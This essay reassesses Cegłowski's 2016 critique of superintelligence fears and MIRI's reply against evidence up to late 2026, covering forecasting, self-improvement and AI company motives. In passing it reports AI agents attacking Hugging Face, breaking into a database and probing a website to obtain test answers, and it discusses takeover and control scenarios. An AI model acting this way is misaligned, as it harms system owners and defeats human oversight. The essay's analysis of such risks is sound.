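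Cegłowski's worry about long chains of reasoning is easier to defend. He listed six premises for Bostrom's argument. If a listener thinks each one is 90% likely, given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is only about 53%. With ten premises it would be 35%. Someone who has agreed with every step may feel far more certain than that. The arithmetic is a good reason not to be certain, but a 53% chance of catastrophe would still be appalling. The argument also doesn't need some of the premises, such as the intelligence explosion.

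### Visitors in robes

Cegłowski asks his audience to imagine robed visitors who want recruits to prepare humanity for the arrival of a UFO in two years. After an hour of talking to them, the listener is completely convinced. On the inside view, which judges their arguments on the merits, the listener should join them. But they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, so on the outside view they are probably a cult. Their brilliant argument for ignoring that impression is also part of the inside view.

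He thought belief in superintelligence looked similar from outside and called it "Religion 2.0". Its believers expect an all-powerful, all-knowing being that will be either benevolent or a devil. Since they plan to build this being themselves, even committed atheists can join. They say everyone must act now, and they need money. Cegłowski counted four ways superintelligence might offer eternal life: through medicine, by scanning the brain into a computer, by reconstructing the dead from other people's memories, or, if the world is already a simulation, by restoring a backup.

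Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) still recommended the comparison with religion to readers ten years later. Parts of the comparison prove little. Urgency and requests for money are just as typical of campaigns to build flood defenses. The promise of immortality is more suspicious, because people badly want it to be true. But it belongs to the hopeful side of the belief, and someone can fear a misaligned machine without expecting a friendly one to resurrect their father. In its reply, MIRI observed that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and that the only way to tell them apart is to look at the arguments and the results.

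### What being persuaded is worth

Cegłowski's point can be put in terms of probability. Suppose that only 1% of strange and alarming claims are true, and that skilled advocates convince a listener of 90% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones. Out of 10,000 claims, he will believe 90 of the 100 true ones and 5,940 of the 9,900 false ones. So when he is convinced, the chance that the claim is true is 90 in 6,030, or about 1.5%, up from 1% before he heard the argument.

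Alexander described the extreme case, in which false arguments are just as convincing as true ones. Being convinced is then no evidence that a claim is true, and a listener who gave it a 1% chance should stay at 1%. A better judge, who finds only 5% of false claims convincing, should move from 1% to about 15%.

Predictions that people can check can shift the odds far more than an hour of brilliant talk. Suppose the claim makes three, and each has an 80% chance of coming true if the claim is right and a 20% chance if it is wrong. Each success multiplies the odds by four, and each failure divides them by four. The convinced listener starts at odds of 1 to 66. If all three predictions come true, the odds become 64 to 66, a probability of about 49%. If all three fail, the probability drops to about one in 4,200.

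In 2016 the case for superintelligence could be put to very few such tests. Cegłowski called it string theory for programmers, because it was fun to think about but could not be tested by experiment. MIRI agreed that this was "a huge problem" and said it tried to avoid research that would turn into groundless speculation. Some evidence has appeared since then. Anyone who accepted Bostrom's steps would have expected capable systems to pursue their tasks in ways their makers never intended, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did in 2026. But people who simply expected AI to be unreliable would have expected trouble too, so this successful prediction should multiply the odds that the argument is right by less than four.

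### The Wright brothers and the two clowns

In its January 2017 reply, MIRI accepted that an idea's weirdness is some evidence against it, but held that argument "screens off" such evidence. If a notorious crank sends a mathematician a proof, his reputation is a good reason to expect a mistake. Once she has checked every line and found none, his reputation no longer matters.

MIRI also thought the outside view could be used against every correct but unusual idea. Many people had wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason lost. If the crop scientist Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, someone taking the outside view would have dismissed him, since almost nobody in history could truthfully say the same. MIRI wanted criticism that works better against false claims than true ones. It imagined one clown who says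 that 2+2=4 and another who says that 2+2=5. Calling the speaker a clown works equally well against both, but showing that a claim implies 0=1 works only against the second.

This is a good standard for criticism, but Cegłowski's doubt was whether listeners can apply it. The mathematician can ignore the crank's reputation because she can check the proof. Someone who cannot follow it has little except the reputation to go on. The numbers from the earlier example show how much this matters. Suppose robed strangers make a claim with a 1% chance of being true, and a group of professors make one with a 20% chance. Both groups convince the listener, who accepts 90% of true claims:

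| How often false claims convince the listener | Strangers' claim is true | Professors' claim is true |
|---|---:|---:|
| 60% of the time | 1.5% | 27% |
| 0.1% of the time | 90% | 99.6% |

Who is speaking hardly matters for the excellent judge in the bottom row, but for the poor judge in the top row it matters more than anything the speakers say. MIRI's principle is therefore right for the first judge and Cegłowski's advice for the second. A clever person could resemble either one when the subject is a machine that nobody has built. Physicists and programmers may have become excellent judges in their own fields because experiments and software crashes kept exposing their mistakes, and then carried their confidence into a field that lacks such feedback.

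MIRI offered some help to people who cannot judge the whole argument. It listed five propositions and said it would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski if it stopped believing any one of them. One was that a system can grow more powerful without growing more benevolent. Another was that AI could improve itself in a feedback loop, with doubling times closer to weeks than years. An outsider can follow whether such claims hold up, even if they could not win a debate with the people who make them.

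The flying example is weaker than it looks, because before 1903 someone who bet against every inventor with a flying machine would have won nearly every time. MIRI made a better point about the harm done when the doubters are wrong. If a test does little harm, people can safely doubt every inventor, because they will change their minds when one of them flies. But if the first correct prediction of a catastrophe is about human extinction, nobody will be left to change their mind.

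Cegłowski also distrusted this kind of reasoning. He described AI alarmism as enormous numbers multiplied by tiny probabilities, a trick that can justify almost anything. Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary unarmed mugger who promises a reward so vast that handing over your wallet seems worthwhile even if he is almost certainly lying. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which argues that high stakes lower the bar for taking a warning seriously, answers that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. Cegłowski could object that the people claiming them have already fallen for the argument. But even the gullible listener above ended up at 1.5%, and few people would board a plane with a 1.5% chance of crashing. The danger would be negligible only if the listener started with a probability far below 1%.

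### Whether the air would burn

Cegłowski opened his talk with the strange fear that an atomic bomb might burn the whole atmosphere, which experts took seriously and then laid to rest. The bomb might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei fused and released enough energy to make more nuclei fuse. Cegłowski dated the fear to 1945, but the physicist Edward Teller had raised it three years earlier at a meeting in Berkeley, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024). Robert Oppenheimer took a train to consult his colleague Arthur Compton, and they decided they needed more experiments. Hans Bethe did the calculations. In an interview in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023), he called the idea "absolute nonsense" and said his only thought at the Trinity test was that the bomb might fail to go off.

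The full calculation, which Teller and two colleagues wrote up in 1946, compares the rate at which fusion adds energy to the hot air with the rate at which radiation carries it away. The fire can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. The physicists deliberately assumed that nitrogen was very reactive, and the loss was still greater at every temperature. At the most dangerous temperature, the loss was only about 1.6 times the gain, but no bomb they were contemplating could have come close to heating the air to that temperature.

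Cegłowski concluded that the physicists could trust their answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well, whereas nobody understands minds. The difference is real, but he made the physics sound more settled than it was. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse before the Trinity test. The 1946 report ends with a call for further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, as the historian Alex Wellerstein notes on his blog, Restricted Data. That year Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in another branch of physics, warned that to an outsider the case for running even the slightest risk looked exceedingly weak. Physicists checked the theory again in 1951, and an accelerator at Oak Ridge supplied the missing measurements. In 1979 two scientists at Livermore showed that neither the air nor the oceans could burn in this way under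 any circumstances.

The story also counts against the outside view. Nobody at Los Alamos settled the matter by asking what sort of person Teller was, or how many earlier predictions of the end of the world had been wrong. That method would have correctly indicated that the air would not ignite, but it would have given the same answer if the air had been flammable.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, has used the same episode to argue for the opposite side. According to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, he wants AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that they will lose control of a superintelligence, and he puts it at 90%. The name refers to a 1959 interview in which Compton reportedly said he had approved the Trinity test after putting the risk at slightly less than three in a million. But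 *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced that number, and the 1946 report gives no probability. Teller and his colleagues could at least compare two rates. Nobody can make such a comparison for AI, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes experts' probabilities as best guesses.

Reassuring calculations can also be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that an expert's estimate of the probability of a disaster holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose a calculation puts the risk at one in a billion, but has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. If the true risk given such a flaw is one in a hundred, the overall risk is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the calculated figure. Such flaws are not rare. *Judicial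 Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites one estimate that as many as one in 100 life-science articles may contain errors serious enough for retraction, and another that one in ten articles in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had flawed statistics.

The same caution applies to Cegłowski. He is a very funny speaker, and he told his audience that he wanted to "vaccinate" them against Bostrom's argument. People who left the hall in Zagreb sure that superintelligence was nonsense may also have been swayed by a brilliant performance on a subject they probably could not judge.

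### A cult or a warning

The outside view depends on what superintelligence is compared with. Cegłowski compared it with doomsday cults. It could also be compared with scientific warnings, which include some famous mistakes but also the correct prediction in 1974 that spray-can gases would damage the ozone layer. Suppose one in 10,000 cult prophecies is true, and one in four scientific warnings. Once convinced, the gullible listener from the earlier example would put the probability at 0.015% in the first case and 33% in the second. The choice of group changes his answer by a factor of more than 2,000, while being convinced changes the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

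The failure of every past prophecy of human extinction is also less informative than it appears, because nobody would be here to record one that came true. It still counts against cults that the dates they announced kept passing without even lesser disasters, and that they rarely gave reasons anyone could check.

Alexander's essay suggests that a person who cannot judge the two groups' arguments should defer to the recognized experts, as Alexander did with the archaeologists. This rule does not favor Cegłowski. Even in 2017, MIRI could name Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and other leading AI researchers on its side. In the survey from late 2023, the median researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. Someone who defers to these people will be much less worried than Tegmark but will not see those who worry as a UFO cult. Alexander himself never used this rule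 against concern about AI risk. In Slate Star Codex's *The Craft And The Codex* (2018), he called AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, "a developing scientific field".

People who think AI will be enormously important are more likely to become AI researchers, so these experts may have accepted part of the argument for superintelligence before they became experts. Deferring to them therefore has a flaw that deferring to archaeologists lacks. But volcanologists were presumably also interested in volcanoes before they entered the field, and people living near a volcano should still listen to them.

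### Whose forecasts held up

A better way to choose judges is by their records. Superforecasters, people who have done unusually well at predicting world events, come closest to using the outside view professionally, since they usually begin by asking how often similar things have happened. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* reported that superforecasters were more optimistic than AI experts.

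They have judged the pace of AI progress poorly. Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a scenario many readers would have grouped with the robed visitors, was among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70–90% as fast as it described.

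The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this only a 7% chance by the end of 2027, although he expected faster progress than most.

Forecasts over a single year were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The largest error was on a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now.

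This record counts against Cegłowski's assumption that extravagant predictions from Silicon Valley deserve especially strong skepticism. People who were very skeptical did worse at predicting how fast the technology would improve than people who took company leaders nearly at their word. Company leaders had an advantage, though, since they could see unreleased systems and were predicting the results of their own plans.

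But the record is much weaker evidence about extinction. Fast progress makes it more likely that people will build a superintelligence fairly soon, but it doesn't show whether that machine would be safe or lethal. Many of the company leaders who judged the pace well are also betting that they can keep the result under control, and no one can yet check that forecast. A superforecaster could be wrong by decades about AI's progress in mathematics and still be right that humanity will survive.

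## Cegłowski's technical objections, ten years on

Half of Cegłowski's arguments are technical objections to superintelligence rather than criticisms of the kind of people who believe in it. They involve cats, emus, webcams and neural networks, and events since 2016 have tested several of these arguments.

Before attacking the case for superintelligence, he set it out in six premises:

1. Thinking minds exist.
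2. The brain is ordinary matter, so engineers could in principle copy it.
3. Many kinds of mind are possible, some of them far more intelligent than people.
4. Computers can still get much smaller and faster.
5. An artificial mind would work, and redesign itself, at the speed of electronics.
6. Whatever goals it had, it would want to keep improving itself.

MIRI praised Cegłowski's summary but found some minor mistakes, including one in premise 6. Bostrom claims that self-improvement, where feasible, would help with many goals, not that every AI will want it. So Cegłowski's idle roommate is a counterexample to premise 6 but not to Bostrom's claim.

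Cegłowski also has the paperclip computer "become sentient" before it turns on people. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers only how well a system performs, so the machine could be dangerous without feeling anything. MIRI thought consciousness and problem-solving were probably separate mysteries. People could see what the agents that attacked Hugging Face had done without settling whether the agents were conscious.

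Cegłowski also complained that nobody can define intelligence. The word can mean humanlike reasoning, skill with language or skill at designing AI, and it may not name a single quantity that a machine could maximize. He was right that the word is unclear, and researchers still haven't agreed on a definition. But MIRI replied that the argument works without one, and this seems correct. A machine that was better than people at writing software, planning and breaking into computers would be worrying whether or not we called it intelligent.

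### Cats, emus and an internet connection

Cegłowski said that Stephen Hawking could not get his cat into a carrier if the cat didn't want to go, however well he understood cats. He chose Hawking because a new AI would also be unable to act physically. It would sit on a server and "have to talk to people to get what it wants", and it might understand people no better than people understand cats. Einstein could have grabbed the cat, but that would not have depended on his intelligence. Cegłowski also cited the Australian army, which set out in the 1930s to massacre emus that were troubling farmers. The soldiers had machine guns, but the emus scattered and got away.

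MIRI answered that an internet connection is enough. Software can trade stocks, hire freelancers, rent computers and copy its own code. If it needed to get a cat into a carrier, it could pay someone on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. People are also easier to influence than cats because they respond to arguments, money and blackmail, all of which can arrive as text.

This was mostly speculation in 2017, but people now let AI agents send their email, buy things for them and operate their computers. The 2026 incidents show that an agent may not need to do much talking. Claude Mythos 5 broke into a company's database without having to persuade anyone, and the Gemini agents trying to get Epoch AI's answers probed its website as well as writing to people.

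In the scenario Cegłowski mocked, the machine uses its brilliant understanding of human emotions to persuade people to connect it to the internet. In practice, companies connect their models to make them more useful, and in Anthropic's exercises a configuration error connected them. Language models have also read far more about people than Hawking could have read about cats.

In June 2026, Hacker News readers discussing the Idle Words talk were still arguing about whether intelligence helps someone get a cat into a carrier. One pointed out that cat owners do it all the time, and that people can even get a tiger into a carrier by drugging its food. Another said that zookeepers have a cleverer method, which is to feed the tiger in the carrier for months and then shut the door on moving day. A third objected that drugging a tiger is brute force, so Cegłowski's point stands. But people invented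 tranquilizers and carriers, which a tiger could not have done, so even if using them counts as brute force, intelligence is a very good way to gain that force.

MIRI noted that people once fought rats with clubs and cats and now use traps, poison and birth control. Australia's methods against emus also improved. The emus defeated a small, badly planned campaign by an officer and two soldiers with two machine guns. When the authorities paid bounties instead, hunters claimed them on more than 57,000 emus in six months of 1934.

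Part of the objection still holds. An agent's accounts, money and computers belong to people who can take them away, and plenty of work still has to be done by hand. It is now doubtful whether an AI could keep its access once people wanted to stop it, and that question belongs to step 4 of the argument, decisive advantage.

### Where there was something to tweak

Cegłowski's best technical observation, made in 2016, was that AI was succeeding because researchers trained fairly simple neural networks on enormous amounts of data, not because anyone had found a complex algorithm that improved itself. That still describes much of what happened next well. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is simple enough to describe in a few pages, and the models improved largely because companies trained bigger ones on more text. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026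 report on how far AI has taken over the company's own research, describes most progress in much the same way, as researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, with really new ideas arriving years apart.

Cegłowski concluded that a trained network was too opaque to improve itself. There was "no place to recursively tweak" it, short of retraining it on even more data. Similarly, he argued that he could not become the greatest neurosurgeon who ever lived by repeatedly operating on the part of his brain that was good at neurosurgery, because brains are too interconnected, and that artificial minds might be too.

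MIRI granted that Cegłowski might be right about the data and said only that the safety problem was worth starting on early. It answered his brain surgery objection by saying that software is different, because an AI that found a more efficient way to do its own arithmetic could install the improvement and restart, or copy its code to build a "child".

An AI can help train a better model even if it can't edit its own network, because much of what it can tweak has turned out to lie outside the network. It can speed up the training code, run the experiments that decide between two designs, or write better practice problems, all without knowing what any particular connection in the network does.

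AI now does a large part of this work. According to Anthropic, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase by May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly exaggerates the gain in productivity. In March it polled 130 of its research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

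One of Anthropic's tests asks models to do almost exactly the tweaking that Cegłowski thought impossible. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

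OpenAI's staff have changed their habits just as quickly. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* found that the median user in its research department generated 56 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. In September 2026, the company said it had reached its target of an AI "research intern", which can complete well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that the amount of work a company hands to agents doesn't show how many researchers the agents could replace, since people still decide what needs doing.

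The largest gap Anthropic found was also in choosing what to do. Its researchers still had better judgment than Claude about which problems mattered, which results to trust and when to give up. To see whether the gap was closing, the company collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared the model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. Anthropic's best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, a striking improvement in five months. The result doesn't make Claude the better researcher, because the human had gone wrong in every case.

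### Why it has taken longer than a weekend

In Cegłowski's example, a joke-telling robot becomes tens of thousands of times funnier between Friday and Monday. Nothing like this has happened. Anthropic said in June that no AI could yet design and develop its own successor without people, and that this might never happen but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was urging an industrywide pause in AI development as it prepared to go public.

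Part of the delay comes from the work people still do themselves. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 95 for coding and experiments and five for people to decide what to try. If AI did the 95 days of work 52 times as fast, the whole project would take about seven days, or roughly 15 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI could not get it below five days while people made the decisions.

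Removing people from the process would remove that limit but leave others. Suppose an AI needs 12 months to redesign itself, and each new version works twice as fast as the one before. The redesigns then take 12 months, six, three and so on, and infinitely many fit into two years, which is the mathematics behind the robot's weekend. If each version also needs two months of training on computers that get no faster, ten redesigns take 44 months, and none can take less than two. If each redesign is also twice as hard as the last, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, and each one takes 14 months, including training.

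A reader of the Idle Words talk made the same point about hardware, arguing that an AI told to train and test a hundred improved versions of itself would use up the available computers. Still, in the 44-month example the tenth redesign works about a thousand times as fast as the original, and most people would call that an explosion despite the time it took. The lack of a sudden jump so far is good evidence against an explosion over a weekend, but much weaker evidence against a slower one.

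The computer scientist Cal Newport rejects the slower one as well. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he calls the labs' talk of self-improving AI a "warmed-over" version of a story that futurists have told since the 1960s. He argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, and that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. He could be right that something is missing. Anthropic also allows that good research judgment might need a new idea on the scale of the Transformer, though the company doubts it. But the story's age is weak evidence against it, because when I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, no computer was yet doing any measurable part of a computer designer's job.

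### Growing up at human speed

Children need years of contact with the world before they can do much, and Cegłowski thought an AI would too. It might learn somewhat faster, but real events take seconds or longer to watch, and the first AI would have only humans to learn from. Among animals, the more intelligent species have longer childhoods. So he expected people would have to look after an AI for decades before it was coordinated enough to enslave them.

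MIRI's counterexample was AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. MIRI wrote that AlphaGo had probably played about as many practice games as Lee, but was about two years old while he was 33. The guess about the games was far off, since AlphaGo trained on tens of millions of games against itself, and Lee would have played only about 100,000 at ten a day from the age of five. The program learned much less from each game than he did, and made up for it by playing very fast.

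MIRI's medical example is better. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, will have seen 100,000 after 20 years. Britain's National Health Service deals with roughly that many people every 3.6 hours. A system trained on one year of the service's records would have the equivalent of about 50,000 years of a doctor's experience.

Cegłowski's point about time still holds where an AI can gain experience only by waiting for events to happen. A year of records from millions of patients can show how a year of treatment turns out, but not what a new drug does after ten years.

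Language models avoided most of the decades-long childhood Cegłowski described because people had already written so much down. In a sense the first capable AIs did have only humans to learn from, as he predicted, but they learned from existing text and at computer speed. In March 2024, Anthropic's best model could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later its successor could complete tasks that take an hour and a half, and a year after that another model reached 12 hours.

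Copying makes the comparison with children even less apt. Every new surgeon has to learn from infancy, however much earlier surgeons knew, but a company can train a model once and then run as many copies as its computers can support. MIRI made the same point in response to Cegłowski's argument about the stranded Professor on *Gilligan's Island*.

### The insecure webcam

Cegłowski named one of his objections the argument from Slavic pessimism. People get everything they build wrong, he said, and haven't managed to make even a webcam secure. Someone had recently exploited a design flaw in a project on Ethereum, a system for writing contracts as software, and drained tens of millions of dollars from it. Cegłowski asked how programmers with this record were supposed to solve ethics, turn it into code, and have the code survive thousands of rounds of self-modification, all on the first attempt.

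This argument gives reason to doubt that engineers can make superintelligence safe, though Cegłowski used it to question whether superintelligence is a danger. If engineers can't build a safe superintelligence but might build an unsafe one, people should worry more. The argument would support his conclusion only if bad engineering also prevented anyone from building the dangerous machine. There is little reason to expect that, since badly engineered products can still work, as insecure webcams do.

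His point about thousands of rounds of self-modification is stronger than he made it sound. If each round has a 99.9% chance of leaving the machine's values intact, the chance that they survive 1,000 rounds is only 37%, and the chance that they survive 5,000 is below 1%. MIRI largely agreed, and took this as a good reason not to attempt a perfect moral code. It hoped instead to build systems that perform limited tasks, have little effect on anything else and let people correct them. If people caught and repaired nine out of ten faults, the chance that the values survive 1,000 rounds would rise to about 90%, but people could make these repairs only while the machine let them.

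Cegłowski's pessimism about security held up very well in 2026. OpenAI failed to keep its agents apart and Anthropic failed to keep its models off the internet, and neither failure required a superintelligence or even a very clever trick. Both happened during security tests, at companies that know more about AI than almost anyone.

The world's most important software was not much better. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an effort to find flaws in that software, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand of high or critical severity. By June, according to Anthropic, the main difficulty had become fixing the flaws fast enough.

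The same ability can help defenders. Claude now reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code. The company checked past incidents on claude.ai and concluded that such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible before they reached users.

Skeptics still use Cegłowski's pessimism to support their case. In *Who Owns the Machines?* (2026), the software engineer Ian Duncan argues that the risk worth worrying about is cheap, AI-powered hacking of brittle infrastructure, not a rogue superintelligence. Both dangers depend on the same vulnerabilities, though he may well be right about which will hurt people first. If a teenager with a cheap model can shut down a hospital's computers, so could a machine pursuing some goal of its own, even if it weren't superintelligent.

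### What experiments can reach

Cegłowski qualified his comparison with string theory by saying that experiments were out of reach "given our current technology". That was fair in 2016, when no system was capable enough to be worth testing for most of the behavior that worried Bostrom. MIRI instead wrote its ideas down precisely, often by imagining a computer of unlimited power, so that someone else could look at the whiteboard and say "Wrong." This is a good way to catch contradictions, but you can't use it to find out what a real machine will do.

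Researchers now have machines to examine, and they can replay a model's decisions with small changes, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. They can't do this with people or with the strings that string theory describes.

Experiments have also begun on a problem at the center of the whole debate, which is how people could supervise a machine more capable than they are. Researchers study it with two AI models, one weak and one strong. The weak model stands in for the people, and the strong one learns from its judgments, including its mistakes. The score is the share of a gap that a method closes:

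share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak model does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a strong model that reached 70% would have recovered half the gap.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave this problem to a group of Claude agents, which proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with each other. Two human researchers had recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of computing. With the floor and ceiling above, the humans would have reached 64.6% and the agents 79.4%. The agents worked perhaps ten times as many hours as the two people, but each hour cost about $22.50.

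So researchers can now study AI risk with experiments that can fail. This one partly failed, because the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to the full-sized models that Anthropic sells. A more basic problem is that the researchers could calculate a score only because they already had the correct answers, which set the ceiling. People supervising a real superintelligence would often not have them.

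MIRI had compared the problem to designing airplanes. A mistake in a sandcastle is harmless, but a test flight can kill the pilot, so airplane designers rely more on theory. Present-day experiments are like tests on the parts of an airplane. They are far better than the pure speculation Cegłowski saw in 2016, but they can't replace the first test of the whole system, which in this case would put everyone at risk.

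| Objection in 2016 | MIRI's reply in 2017 | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Cats and emus:** an AI would have to talk people into things | An internet connection is enough | Wrong about access; whether an AI could keep it against opposition is unsettled |
| **Actual AI:** progress comes from data, with nothing to tweak | Perhaps, but the problem is worth an early start | Largely right about data and simple networks, wrong about tweaking |
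| **Brain surgery:** a mind can't operate on itself | Software can patch or copy itself | AI does much of the work on its successors; people still set the direction, and no overnight explosion has occurred |
| **Childhood:** an AI must grow up slowly | Machines can pool experience | Wrong about decades, right where learning has to wait for events |
| **Slavic pessimism:** nobody can build anything secure | Then build limited systems that people can correct | Right, and a reason for more worry |
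| **String theory:** no experiment can test it | A huge problem | Out of date for present systems, still true of a superintelligence |

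## What believing in superintelligence does to behavior and attention

Cegłowski also thought that belief in superintelligence makes people in the technology industry try to take control of everything and distracts them from the harm their products already do. Both complaints could be fair even if all his technical objections failed and superintelligence proved possible, because a true belief can still have bad effects.

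### Six powers

Bostrom's book lists six abilities an AI would need to take over the world: amplifying its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. In the talk published on Idle Words, Cegłowski said that believers in Silicon Valley seemed to be working through the same list themselves, which he called AI cosplay. Their excuse, he said, was that if a machine is going to take over the world, clever people had better take it over first and fix it. He had seen some of them call people they considered ineffective "non-player characters", the video game term for characters that no human controls.

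Cegłowski's favorite example was Sam Altman, who then ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in startups. Altman had assigned teams to reinvent cities and, according to Cegłowski, was secretly doing political work to swing that year's election. Cegłowski didn't mention OpenAI, which Altman had helped found less than a year earlier and now runs.

Altman was a shrewd choice, but the list is a poor test. An oil company also needs strategy, research, persuasion and high productivity, so it would meet four of the six criteria even if no one there had heard of Bostrom. Mark Zuckerberg is a useful comparison because he never shared the fear. Facebook grew as aggressively as any company Chiang described, and in 2025 Zuckerberg set up a superintelligence division and reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million to join it. Ambitious people in technology evidently don't need a frightening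 belief to behave like this. Cegłowski's argument would need evidence that someone sought power because of the belief itself.

### Someone other than Google

In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had decided that almost certainly no one could. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI. The emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

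OpenAI's founders took the danger of an AI dictatorship seriously, and within two years they suspected one another of wanting that power. By September 2017 they were negotiating over who would control a new for-profit company. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and another founder, Greg Brockman. He reminded them that they had started OpenAI to prevent such a dictatorship, which Musk feared Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create, and said the structure they were discussing would give Musk a path to absolute control. He also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and how it fitted in with his political goals.

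In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky, who had done the most to warn against the AI industry, had probably done more than anyone to speed up the development of human-level AI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many of its builders in the subject, helped DeepMind find funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been partly teasing, but his account supports Cegłowski's argument better than anything about Altman's personality does.

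Founders' explanations of their own motives deserve some suspicion, since saving humanity sounds better than getting rich. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI might have tested those explanations. He accused the company of betraying its nonprofit origins, but *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury never reached that question. After three weeks of testimony, the jurors took about two hours to find that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the case, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

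The journalist Karen Hao compared the leading AI companies to colonial empires in *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI. She thought the company's mission of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity might have begun as sincere idealism, but that it became an excellent way to attract talent and money and push aside objections, and was vague enough to fit almost any change of plan.

Instrumental convergence could also explain what Hao saw. Someone who wants to save the world from AI and someone who wants to rule it with AI both need researchers, computers and money first, so for years they may do the same things. The believers need not be imitating a machine. This makes their behavior easier to forgive but no less worrying, because we can't tell which kind of person we are dealing with until they have the power.

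Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI partly over safety, justifies building AI much as Altman did in 2015. It says that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier rather than leave it to others. Suppose a careless company would cause a catastrophe 20% of the time and a careful one 10%. If the careful company joins in and has an even chance of finishing first, the overall risk drops to 15%, which would make joining well worth it. But if it has misjudged itself and is no more careful than its rival, the risk is still 20%, and one more company is building a dangerous technology.

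Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, complained in an October 2026 letter to AI researchers that each American company claims to be the only one that would use the technology morally (Bengio (2026), in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*). These claims can't all be true. An outsider would want to see commitments that require a company to give something up. Anthropic had pledged to halt development if it failed to control the risks, but it removed that pledge in February 2026, according to The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

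### The believers who left

Believing in superintelligence doesn't necessarily make people want to build it. Yudkowsky is about as convinced as anyone, and he wants nobody to build it. MIRI now campaigns for an international halt, and a newer group, PauseAI, has held protests asking for much the same thing.

People inside the companies have also responded to the same fear in opposite ways. Jacob Coxon spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before resigning in September 2026. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger but stayed at the company. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic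 didn't yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

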